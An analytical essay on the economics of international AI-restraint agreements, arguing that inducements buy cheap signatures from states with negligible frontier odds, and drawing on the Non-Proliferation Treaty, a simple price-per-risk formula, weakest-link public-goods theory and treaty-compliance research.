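# Why inducements for AI restraint are cheapest for the states whose restraint matters least

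## The bargain and the states it would be offered to

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, do this work. Many researchers worry that future systems could help someone engineer a pathogen or could escape their developers' control, and neither danger would be confined to the developer's host state. Some proposals for international agreements therefore offer states something in return for accepting limits on frontier AI.

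Restraint here means a state's commitment not to develop frontier AI itself and not to let others do so on its territory. The commitment covers territory because private companies build most frontier systems, and a company that one government forbids to train a model can look for a data center in another country. An inducement is a benefit that other states offer in return for restraint, such as money, access to models, computing power, technology or security assurances.

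### What a state would be promising

The burden on a government would depend on the agreement it signed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft detailed enough to give an idea of that burden. Members would prohibit any training run that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP), and would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only with approval and monitoring. The ceiling is low enough that a signatory could not lawfully repeat from scratch the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24.

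Scher and colleagues would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a monitored facility. That threshold is low enough that nobody could get far past the ceiling with an undeclared cluster. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need roughly two to four years to perform 10^24 operations, depending on the number format. The proposal would also restrict research into better training algorithms, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations. People could keep using existing AI systems.

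Even a country without a notable AI company would take on some obligations under such an agreement. Inspectors would visit its larger university clusters, and some of its computer scientists would have to change their research topics. For most governments, these burdens are modest.

One reason to offer inducements is to bring more states into the agreement. If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably take their place in a couple of years. Somebody has to persuade or compel those other actors, and a state that gains from an agreement has less reason to cheat on it than one that joined under threat of sanctions. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, also argues from fairness. The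 first countries to develop advanced AI may take an outsized share of the gains and make it harder for others to catch up, so an agreement that also restricted those others would need to give them part of the gains.

### The nuclear model

The usual model for such bargains is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text is published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, and treats all others as non-nuclear. Under Article II, the non-nuclear states undertook not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, accept them from anyone, or seek help in making them. Under Article III, they agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check all the nuclear material in their peaceful programs. In return, Article IV recognized a right to civilian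 nuclear energy and committed all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for the needs of developing regions. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. These terms were the same for a state with a large reactor industry and for one with no reactor at all. The inducement was itself nuclear technology, some of which brings a state closer to a weapon.

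### Three proposals for AI

Governments have not yet signed an Article IV for AI, but there are many ideas about what it could include. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, groups the possible benefits by where they arise in the industry. Leading states and companies could share the inputs to AI development: computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. They could share finished systems, either through applications and APIs (interfaces that let other software use a model) or by releasing models for anyone to download. They could also share the proceeds, through cash transfers, equity in AI companies or a global development fund.

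Dennis and colleagues mainly consider sharing AI benefits with low- and middle-income countries, which they define, following the World Bank, as those with a national income per head of $14,005 or less in 2023. They note that leading states could make access to benefits conditional on following safety rules, which would turn benefit sharing into an inducement. Their report covers much more than restraint, however. One motive they describe is technological self-determination, the wish of more countries to develop their own AI and have a say in the technology's direction. Shared computing power serves that wish directly, but it is an odd inducement for restraint because it leaves the recipient better able to do what it has promised not to do.

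Model access has a different weakness, which is that markets may spread the technology anyway and make benefit sharing redundant, as Clare, Manning and Dennis point out in a summary under the same title. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models through an API is falling fast. A government will not give up much for something its citizens can already buy cheaply or download for free. An offer of access is worth more where the leading states keep their best systems off the market, or where the recipient lacks the electricity and connectivity to use the systems already available.

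Security assurances do not fit neatly into any of these groups. A leading state could promise protection in a conflict, or share defensive systems against cyberattacks and pandemics. Clare and colleagues mention such defensive applications and suggest that sharing benefits could make "losing" an AI race seem less damaging. A government that wants frontier AI mainly because it fears a rival's might value such assurances more than cash.

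O'Keefe's proposal, named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, would create a club of states. Members would regulate frontier development within their own borders, share the benefits of safe systems, and coordinate to keep outsiders from undercutting them. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core because together they contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain and can shut others out of it. Most states willing to accept these commitments could join. The members that stand to gain most from frontier AI would pay, and members in the Global South would be the main recipients. Recipients could choose among subsidized model access, help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash.

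In exchange, O'Keefe asks members to regulate AI. They could keep building frontier AI as long as they held their developers to common safety standards, which is a looser promise than restraint and easier to make. But O'Keefe also points out that a state might collect its chips or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and then leave, a problem any stricter bargain would share. O'Keefe concludes that benefits have to be useful to the recipient and still robust to its defection. API access does well on that test because the supplier can switch it off, which isn't possible with a copy of the weights.

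Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ask for the most. In their draft the United States and China would stop as well, whereas the nuclear powers of 1968 kept their arsenals and O'Keefe's core members would keep their AI companies. The two governments would be the first members of an Executive Council and would bring as many other countries as they could into the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join once they understand the risks. They suggest offering reluctant states security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions if those offers fail. States with significant power, or with particular leverage over AI development, might later get seats on the council, a larger inducement for the states that matter most. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does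 not exist.

Dennis et al. and O'Keefe both direct most of the benefits toward poorer countries. This makes sense as development policy, but as a way of buying restraint it directs money away from most of the places where anyone could build a frontier model. China is a large exception, since the World Bank still counted it as a middle-income country in 2023.

### How unequal the field is

A state's frontier odds are the chance that it would reach the AI frontier within a stated period if it tried. A rich country that has never tried may therefore have better odds than a poorer one with a national AI strategy. Nobody can observe these odds directly, so the most common proxy is computing power, which can be counted.

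Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives the most recent estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*. Using customs records to estimate where AI chips have gone, it reported on October 27, 2026 that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Split evenly among the other 191 members of the United Nations, the remaining 18 percent or so would give each less than a tenth of one percent, and the real distribution is surely more uneven.

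The gap may be growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate, puts the American share of new computing power at 78 percent for the first half of 2026. It also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at 18 percent by number, and attributes the difference from the 10 percent to China's reliance on weaker chips and to export controls. The report wrongly places Epoch AI inside the University of Washington, so these two figures deserve some caution.

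Chips can also be counted by the company that owns them rather than by location. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A data center in a third country may therefore add to that country's share of chips without giving its government a model or the people who could train one.

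China's position shows that computing power and AI capability are only loosely related. China has about a seventh of America's computing power, and its companies have less money to invest. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Microsoft alone spent approximately $80 billion on AI in 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Yet Brookings puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier, a small gap for a country so far behind in hardware. Smuggling is part of the explanation. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6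 million. A state with a modest share of the world's chips can evidently stay close to the frontier if it has enough engineers and determination, which is a reason not to estimate a state's chances of reaching the frontier from its chips alone.

After these two, there are few plausible entrants, meaning states outside the present leaders whose odds of reaching the frontier are high enough that they might seriously try. Dennis and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were pursuing frontier capabilities and could eventually join the leading group. Saudi Arabia may be a plausible entrant too. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to keep building data centers with both Gulf states, under safeguards that would stop them from overtaking the American lead in computing power. It also recommended wider access to AI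 applications abroad, to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. This approach already comes close to an inducement, though without a treaty.

Germany and Japan are harder to place. Both have long been leaders in conventional supercomputing but, like France, had only a marginal role in AI clusters when Epoch AI surveyed the field in May 2025. They have the wealth to change that. States could also pool their efforts. Clare and colleagues describe shared computing facilities modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many governments fund together. Several countries that would be unlikely to succeed alone might be a plausible entrant together.

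All of these states lose ground over time, at least by one measure. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace held, the total rose roughly tenfold between January 2025 and December 2026, and the share of a country that added nothing shrank to a tenth of what it was. But Scher and colleagues observe that better algorithms and data quickly raise what a model of a given size can do. Any fixed level of capability therefore gets easier to reach, even as a latecomer falls further behind the frontier. If the danger begins at some fixed level, a state could become dangerous without ever catching up.

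A minor state is one with negligible odds of reaching the AI frontier, however large or important it is otherwise. The Netherlands probably qualifies, even though a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced AI chips require. Which states could plausibly reach the frontier is a matter of judgment, but a generous list might include a dozen, leaving about 180 minor states.

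Suppose a coalition with a limited budget wants its agreement to look global. States that never expected to build frontier AI have little to give up, and most of them would probably settle for little, perhaps for access to models that they could soon have bought anyway. France or the Emirates would want more, and China far more. The coalition might collect 150 signatures for less than the cost of bringing in those few states, but if it stopped there, every company now training frontier models could continue.

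## What a state would ask for its restraint, and how much risk that restraint removes

The worry that a coalition could collect 150 signatures and change almost nothing comes from a short argument in which the states offering inducements are buyers and the states promising restraint are sellers.

1. A state's reservation price, the smallest inducement for which it would accept restraint, rises with its frontier odds.
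2. The risk that its restraint removes also rises with its frontier odds.
3. Buyers tend to count signatures, or have a fixed budget that the strongest states would use up.
4. Buyers therefore end up with many promises that change little.

The price of a state's restraint and the risk that restraint removes both rise with the state's strength. If they rose in strict proportion, a dollar would buy the same amount of safety from a weak state as from a strong one. They don't, and simple algebra shows where they diverge.

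### The price of a promise

The algebra has six quantities, all in money except the first:

- p is the state's frontier odds.
- V is the value of success to the state.
- K is the cost of trying, which includes chips, data centers, electricity and staff.
- S is the cost of signing in sovereignty or prestige.
- F is the buyer's cost of negotiating with one party and monitoring it.
- H is the harm to others if the state succeeds.

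A government that tries to reach the frontier spends K for certain and gains V with probability p. It will try only if pV is greater than K, or in other words if its odds are better than K/V. By promising not to try, such a government gives up pV − K. A government with worse odds gives up nothing, because it was never going to build. Both bear the cost S of submitting to the agreement, so the reservation price is:

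price = max(0, pV − K) + S

Restraint removes an expected harm of pH if the state would have tried, and nothing otherwise. The buyer pays the reservation price plus F. For a state that would have tried, the cost per unit of risk removed is therefore:

(pV − K + S + F) / pH = V/H + (F + S − K) / pH

V/H is the cost of compensating the state for the prize it gives up, per dollar of expected harm avoided. It doesn't depend on the state's odds of success, because a state with twice the odds gives up twice the expected prize and spares others twice the expected harm. If success would bring a state $500 billion and do $1 trillion of harm to others, this part of the cost is 50 cents per dollar of expected harm avoided.

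The amounts in F + S − K do not depend on the state's odds. The buyer pays F and S once per signature, whether the state is strong or weak, and subtracts K because a state that does not try saves the cost of trying. Because F + S − K is divided by the risk removed, pH, it affects the price per unit of risk most when the odds are low.

If F + S is smaller than K, the discount outweighs the fixed costs, and the best purchase is a state that barely finds the attempt worthwhile. Such a state expects to gain little more than it would spend, so it will give up the attempt for very little. If F + S is larger than K, the best purchase is the strongest entrant, because its restraint removes the most risk for each set of fixed costs.

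Restraint from a state below that point is a poor purchase in either case. The buyer spends F + S and removes no risk, so the cost per unit of risk removed is infinite, even when the state's signature is cheap.

### Three states

In this illustration, V is $500 billion, K is $20 billion, F is $1 billion and S is zero, so trying pays for any state with more than a 4 percent chance of reaching the frontier. The table shows the risk removed as the percentage-point drop in that chance.

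| Frontier odds | Expected prize (pV) | Reservation price | Buyer's total cost | Risk removed | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5bn | $0 | $1bn | None | No risk removed |
| 5% | $25bn | $5bn | $6bn | 5 points | $1.2bn |
| 30% | $150bn | $130bn | $131bn | 30 points | About $4.4bn |

The money needed to get the strongest state to sign could instead buy signatures from 131 states like the weakest, but the buyer would be no safer. The state with 5 percent odds is better value than the strongest. Its restraint costs little more than a quarter as much per point of risk removed, because the $20 billion it saves covers most of what it gives up.

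So a fixed budget doesn't have to lead to useless promises. A coalition with $100 billion could not afford the strongest state, but it could afford every state with 5 percent odds if there are no more than 16. It would end up with the weakest states only if it wanted as many signatures as possible. The argument therefore depends mostly on its premise about how buyers behave.

The ranking also depends on how much each government values the sovereignty or prestige it would lose by signing. If each valued that loss at $25 billion, the strongest entrant would be the better purchase. The total would be $156 billion for that state, which has 30 percent odds, and $31 billion for the state with 5 percent odds, or $5.2 billion and $6.2 billion per percentage point, respectively.

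The best and worst purchases can be states with nearly the same odds. With S back at zero, a state with odds of 4.1 percent costs the buyer $1.5 billion and removes 4.1 points of risk, while a state with odds of 3.9 percent costs $1 billion and removes none. No government could measure odds that precisely, and the seller has no reason to help. Buyers of forest conservation know this problem well.

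Whether restraint is worth buying depends on the harm, H. If H is $1 trillion, each percentage point of risk removed is worth $10 billion to the rest of the world, and both states that would try are worth paying. If H is $300 billion, each point is worth $3 billion, and only the state with 5 percent odds is worth paying. More generally, if H is larger than V and the saving K covers the fixed costs, restraint is worth buying from every state that would try, including the strongest.

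### A precedent from nuclear diplomacy

The closest formal precedent is Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008), which models the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a purchase. A group of nuclear powers offers payments to pairs of rival states, each of which wants the bomb for itself but not for its rival. In the solution that Verdier fits to the treaty, the payment to a state equals the intensity of its rivalry minus the cost of building a weapon and the sanction for staying out. Rivalry intensity and building cost correspond roughly to pV and K. The formula above has no term for the sanction, which would further reduce the payment. A coalition that can cut a state off from chips can pay it less, although making threats credible has its own costs.

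Verdier's buyers also face a cost for each deal, much like F. A single treaty takes less negotiation than separate deals, but it gives every member as much as the most demanding one requires. Under plausible conditions, the cheapest solution is to sign up undemanding states on the treaty's terms alone, offer more to states in the middle, and leave out the most demanding ones. Verdier places Mexico, Bolivia and Senegal among the countries that would probably have settled for much less than the treaty offered. South Korea, in the middle group, gave up a French plant for separating plutonium after the United States threatened to stop supplying reactor fuel and promised to keep its forces in the country. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the treaty.

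The ratification record gives some support to the idea that more capable states hold out for more. Verdier compared how quickly 157 countries ratified, using wealth and population as signs of how easily each could afford a weapons program. At any given time, a country was about 35 percent less likely to ratify if its wealth was one standard deviation above average, and about 23 percent less likely if its population was. Countries in a lasting rivalry with a neighbor were 41 percent less likely to ratify, while a superpower's promise of defense raised the ratification rate by 71 percent outside the Americas. Slow ratification is only indirect evidence that a state was asking for more. A rich country may also have delayed because it had a larger nuclear industry to open to inspectors, which belongs under S rather than pV in the formula.

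Verdier's model leaves out the most demanding states because its nuclear powers place the same value on every state that disarms, and they stop bidding once a state asks for more than that. Because the model counts signatures, a promise from Saint Lucia, which Verdier notes is not known for nuclear ambitions, is worth as much as one from India. If each promise were valued at pH instead, its value would rise with the state's odds, and the buyers might have good reason to keep bidding for the most demanding states.

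It is harder to say whether governments offer inducements this way. Diplomats probably drift toward collecting signatures, because signatures are easier to count than averted risk, but Verdier assumes that governments value each state's restraint equally and doesn't test this. Scher and colleagues seek nearly universal membership but build their coalition around the United States and China, so a long list of members need not mean that governments have neglected the important states.

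### States differ in more than their odds

The three-state example varies only the odds, but in reality V could also differ greatly between two states with equal odds. One government may want frontier AI for economic growth, and another because it fears what a rival would do with the technology. What the second government would ask for its restraint depends on whether the rival stops too.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates the payoffs for a leading state and a follower considering a joint pause. Gan assumes, for illustration, that each state values survival at 1 and control over strategic affairs at 4, and that they split control equally if both race. Once costs and the chance of catastrophe are included, each state gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0.6 and the state that advances gets 3.2.

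A state that expects its rival to race would therefore want a payment of at least 0.4 to pause alone. If the rival will pause as well, the state gains 1.5 compared with a race and needs no payment to sign. It would still do better by cheating, so both governments must spend some of their gains on monitoring. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

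Two near-equals may each accept the other's restraint in return for their own, which is an important exception to the rule that stronger states demand more. But the exception depends on terms that both can accept. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place, and advises the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. A pause that preserved the American lead would require China to give up a large potential gain, so China would again demand a lot in return.

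The cost of trying, K, also varies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the fixed capital costs of frontier AI as daunting and still increasing. The $20 billion in the example is a quarter of what Microsoft spent on AI in 2025. A higher K makes trying pointless for more states, which lowers their prices but also means their promises would remove no risk. Pooling has the opposite effect, because each member of a joint project faces a smaller K. The same paper considers a joint project in which the United States would share costs with allies such as Britain, Canada and the Netherlands.

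The sovereignty cost S depends partly on how the buyers write the agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects governments to prefer terms that let them leave if their view of the risks changes. An easy exit would lower S but also shorten the period for which the buyers can count on restraint. Finke also assumes that governments care less about sovereignty when they take the danger more seriously, citing the international nuclear inspections that many accepted in the 1960s.

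Monitoring a state probably costs more the better its odds of catching the leader. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Verdier similarly finds that a state that gains more from a weapon needs stiffer sanctions to keep its promise. Monitoring a minor state with a few university clusters would cost much less than the $1 billion in Gan's example implies. That makes its signature even more attractive to a buyer who counts signatures, but it also means the buyer wastes less money on it.

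A realistic F would also count some failures. In Gan's example, the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence has only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret program in time. It deters because cheating is a bad gamble, but a government that misjudged the gamble and cheated anyway would probably succeed. The buyer of a strong state's promise should therefore treat the risk removed as somewhat less than pH.

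H depends on how carefully a state would build. Gan assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. If the two began with equal knowledge, after a year a system of given capability would be about 1.7 times as dangerous in the follower's hands as in the leader's. Restraint by a careless state with modest odds could then be worth more than restraint by a careful state with somewhat better odds.

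Some of what a state would gain from frontier AI is influence that other states would lose, so it counts toward both V, the value to the builder, and H, the harm to everyone else. This makes it more likely that H exceeds V, especially for a government that wants AI in order to dominate its neighbors. Paying such a government to hold back would be very expensive, but possibly still worth the money.

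### When others keep building

The harm that one more developer adds depends on what the others are doing, although we have so far treated the harm from each state's success as separate. Suppose the leading states' race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the figure in Gan's scenario. A newcomer whose project had an independent 10 percent chance of causing the same catastrophe would raise the total only to 82 percent. If the leaders had stopped and nobody else was building, the newcomer would raise it from zero to 10 percent, so its restraint would remove five times as much risk.

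In Gan's simulations of a leader and a follower, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research while the follower races on. If the follower pauses too, the chance falls to 27 percent, only two points lower. The follower's promise matters mainly because it allows a longer pause. If the leader pauses alone for more than 12 months, the follower overtakes it, but a joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent.

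These results depend on the strong assumption that the first state to complete its program removes the danger from the other, perhaps through some defensive intervention. If both states instead run their programs to completion after the 24-month pause, the chance of catastrophe is 79 percent. Gan's inputs are judgments taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The percentages are not forecasts, but they show that the same promise can reduce risk a great deal or very little, depending on what happens after it expires.

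The same logic applies to several entrants. Suppose three states each have an independent 30 percent chance of success, and one success is enough to cause the whole harm. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. It falls to 51 percent if one state holds back, 30 percent if two do, and zero if all three do. If each state's restraint costs $131 billion, the buyer pays about $8.9 billion per percentage point of risk removed for the first state, $6.2 billion for the second and $4.4 billion for the third. Stopping after the first state would therefore cost the most per point. If a fourth developer outside the agreement were certain to succeed, buying restraint from all three states would not reduce the risk.

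Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described three ways in which individual contributions can make up a public good. Usually the public good is the sum of the contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets the largest, as when many people pursue a single prize and only one needs to succeed. One project can reach the frontier for the whole world, so reaching it follows the best-shot rule and preventing it follows the weakest-link rule.

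Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary contributions fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than in the ordinary case. Nobody can leave the work to others, because every member has a veto over the result. This is encouraging for an AI agreement only if each member wants the result enough to do its part.

A single country can prevent the world from eradicating a disease. In the model in Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication*, a country eliminates a disease by immunizing enough of its population, about 83 percent for polio, and the world eradicates it only if every country does so. The last country therefore decides the outcome for everyone, but it considers only its own benefit. Its incentive to immunize weakens as other countries succeed, because fewer infections reach it from abroad. Barrett concludes that, without enforcement, eradication can fail even when it is in the world's interest.

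A country that holds out from an AI agreement may have a stronger motive than one that holds out from eradicating a disease. The last country with a disease merely loses interest in eliminating it once others have done so, while the last AI developer has the frontier to itself. In Gan's game, a state gets 3.2 from advancing alone and 1.0 from racing, so each additional signature could make holding out more tempting. The last state can also ask for more, since everything the buyers have already paid for depends on whether it joins. Buyers could avoid this by making every payment conditional on all the plausible entrants joining.

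Buyers may not pay for the restraint of the last state they need, even when it is cheap. Some countries could not eliminate smallpox without help, and Barrett (2007) reports in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that raising the money was difficult even though the benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1. In the first seven years of the campaign, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Governments that were so reluctant to pay for vaccines in poor countries would probably be even more reluctant to send a rich rival $130 billion.

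The weakest-link argument is sometimes a reason to include every country, and Scher and colleagues say that a halt must extend to all of them. Smallpox eradication did have to include every country, because the virus could survive anywhere with enough people to infect. Barrett suggested in 2004 that the success of polio eradication might depend on a single Nigerian state, Kano. Most countries could not produce a frontier model, so they are more like Monaco and Montenegro in climate policy, which, as a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* points out, emit too little for their cooperation to be necessary. The argument therefore supports paying a great deal for the restraint of the last plausible entrant, but it gives no reason to pay a state that could never become one.

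That group could grow once the leaders stop advancing, because other states could catch up more easily. Finke describes a state that stays outside an agreement, starts far behind, and then acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. It would be roughly level with the leading members once it had a data center for the chips. The fastest frontier data center so far took around four months to build, and the fastest planned one-gigawatt center, which would use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, should take 12. A state outside an agreement among today's capable states could thus become its weakest link within a year.

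### Where the chips and researchers go

A state that keeps its promise may still remove less risk than its odds suggest, because the people and machines that gave it those odds can move elsewhere. If a share L of the risk reappears in other places, restraint removes only (1 − L)pH. If half reappears, the cost per point of risk removed doubles, from $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion for the state with 5 percent odds and to about $8.7 billion for the one with 30 percent odds.

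How much of the risk reappears elsewhere depends on what made the state a plausible entrant. If its main advantages were cheap electricity and a government willing to pay, a project that left would lose both. If it had one unusually good company, that company could take most of the risk with it if it moved. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that many leading American AI companies already use foreign subsidiaries and contractors to get around taxes and regulations, and ask whether these arrangements would make it harder for the US government to shut development down. They also leave open how competitive other countries could become with their own computing power or with model weights obtained from American developers.

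Chips are the easiest of these resources to track. Barnett and Scher point out that large numbers of them are hard to hide and few companies make them, although better algorithms and new chip producers could weaken this form of control. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips from the factory and searching for existing ones using supply-chain records, electricity use and surprise inspections. If that worked, a company could not simply ship its chips to a country outside the agreement.

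Researchers are more of a problem because they can carry much of what they know across a border without breaking any export rule, and a ban on their work gives them a reason to leave. A research ban that covers only the strongest states would drive some of them to places with fewer rules and perhaps less interest in safety. A project there might be less likely to succeed than the one they left, but do more harm if it did.

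Some of the displacement may benefit the states paying for restraint. Chip supply is limited, so when a state gives up its own program, others can buy the chips it would have bought. If the leading states pay others to stop while continuing themselves, their own companies are the most likely buyers of those chips. Restraint in France could then speed up development in the United States, and the payments would have concentrated the risk instead of reducing it.

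Displacement also changes what a minor state's promise is worth, because the promise covers companies on the state's territory as well as the state's own projects. A country with plenty of electricity but no AI researchers has negligible odds by itself. But if France and the Emirates signed and it did not, its odds could rise to those of any company that moved there.

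## Whether members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have held back anyway

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them when he spoke, and nine have them now. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 190 countries have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to its inspections.

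This record would look much the same if the treaty had changed nothing, as long as most members never had the wish or the means to build a bomb. Such states had little reason to hesitate because they gave up nothing by joining. An offer has a selection problem when it mainly attracts those whose acceptance changes least, and counting members doesn't measure how serious that problem is.

### Promises that ask for little

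Political scientists have debated this question since the 1990s, mostly about other treaties. Several scholars had found that states usually comply with treaties even when nobody punishes violators, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, objected that governments choose which treaties to sign, so they may comply because those treaties require little of them. The three imagined a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking the possibility that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals switched to easier music.

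Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to reduce them. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to uphold a 5 percent cut. Even permanent retaliation cannot uphold a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Governments that dislike punishing each other will therefore tend to sign shallow agreements and comply with them. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent, which was close to what both governments already planned, so even perfect compliance would have been unremarkable.

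By this measure, the Non-Proliferation Treaty was deep for some members and shallow for others. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010) recounts that American intelligence predicted in 1957 that Sweden would produce its first nuclear weapons in about 1961, and also listed Canada and Japan among the ten leading candidates. All three later joined as non-nuclear states and so gave up weapons that were within their reach, whereas Saint Lucia accepted the same terms without giving up anything. Downs and colleagues suspected that agreements with many members tend to be shallow, although they did not know whether governments have to choose between a demanding agreement and a large one. The treaty suggests that an agreement can be both when it is demanding for only a few of its members.

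### Screening and constraining

A treaty screens if it attracts states that would have complied anyway, and it constrains if it changes what states do. To separate the two effects, *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) examines Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Members that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for foreign goods and services. The IMF neither rewards countries directly for accepting nor punishes them for refusing.

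In yearly records of up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted the IMF's article against restricting payments restricted them about 26 percent of the time, and the others about 76 percent. But much of the change came before acceptance. Among countries that eventually accepted, the share with restrictions dropped from 70 to 31 percent about four years beforehand. The IMF usually urged a country to accept only after the country had removed most of its restrictions. After adjusting for causes that nobody can observe directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, von Stein concluded that the promise had little effect of its own.

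Beth Simmons, whose earlier study von Stein had reanalyzed, disagreed. Simmons had found that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, and von Stein's method lowered that estimate to 13 points. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005) attributes most of the difference to other changes in the model, especially its treatment of time. With those choices held constant, correcting for selection lowers the estimate by only about four points. When Simmons and Hopkins instead compared countries that had accepted the article with similar ones that hadn't, they found an effect close to the original.

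Simmons and Hopkins also argue that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. A government may join only because it intends to comply, and later resist a temptation to break its word because doing so would damage its reputation. Even good behavior before signing could be an effect of the treaty, if a government changed its policy to qualify.

This last possibility matters for anyone offering inducements, because a state that closed a frontier AI project to qualify for a payment would look, on the day it signed, exactly like one that had never had a project. Anyone who looked only at conduct after signature would miss the closure, which was the most important thing the payment had bought.

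Inducements also change who joins. A promise made without one, such as Article VIII, appeals mainly to governments that already favor the policy. A large enough inducement could bring in some that don't, and those are the ones worth inducing. But under a uniform offer, which gives every state the same inducement regardless of its odds of reaching the frontier, governments that would have joined anyway would receive it too.

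### Estimates for the nuclear treaty

The order in which states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty is consistent with a selection problem. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar analyzed when states joined between 1968 and 2000, in a study Potter considers perhaps the most careful of its kind. They found that states in safe surroundings joined relatively quickly, as did those for which building a bomb would have been technically or economically difficult, while states with more to give up tended to join late. Verdier's ratification data show the same pattern, as does ratification of the regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons from areas such as Latin America. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li (2008) found that among the 109 states eligible for one of these treaties, those with military conflicts or nuclear-related resources were less likely to ratify.

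But a state that joined late may still have changed its behavior because it joined, and a state that joined early may have wanted the bomb later and been bound by the treaty. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, the second part of the same review, describes three kinds of member. Some countries never wanted the bomb and joined for the technology and the goodwill. Others wanted it but gave in to pressure from allies, the offer of technology or the fear of isolation. In a few, a new government may have wanted the bomb but stayed in the treaty its predecessor had joined because withdrawing would have been too conspicuous. The treaty made no difference to the first group and may have restrained the other two, but countries in those two have good reason to pretend that they never wanted the bomb.

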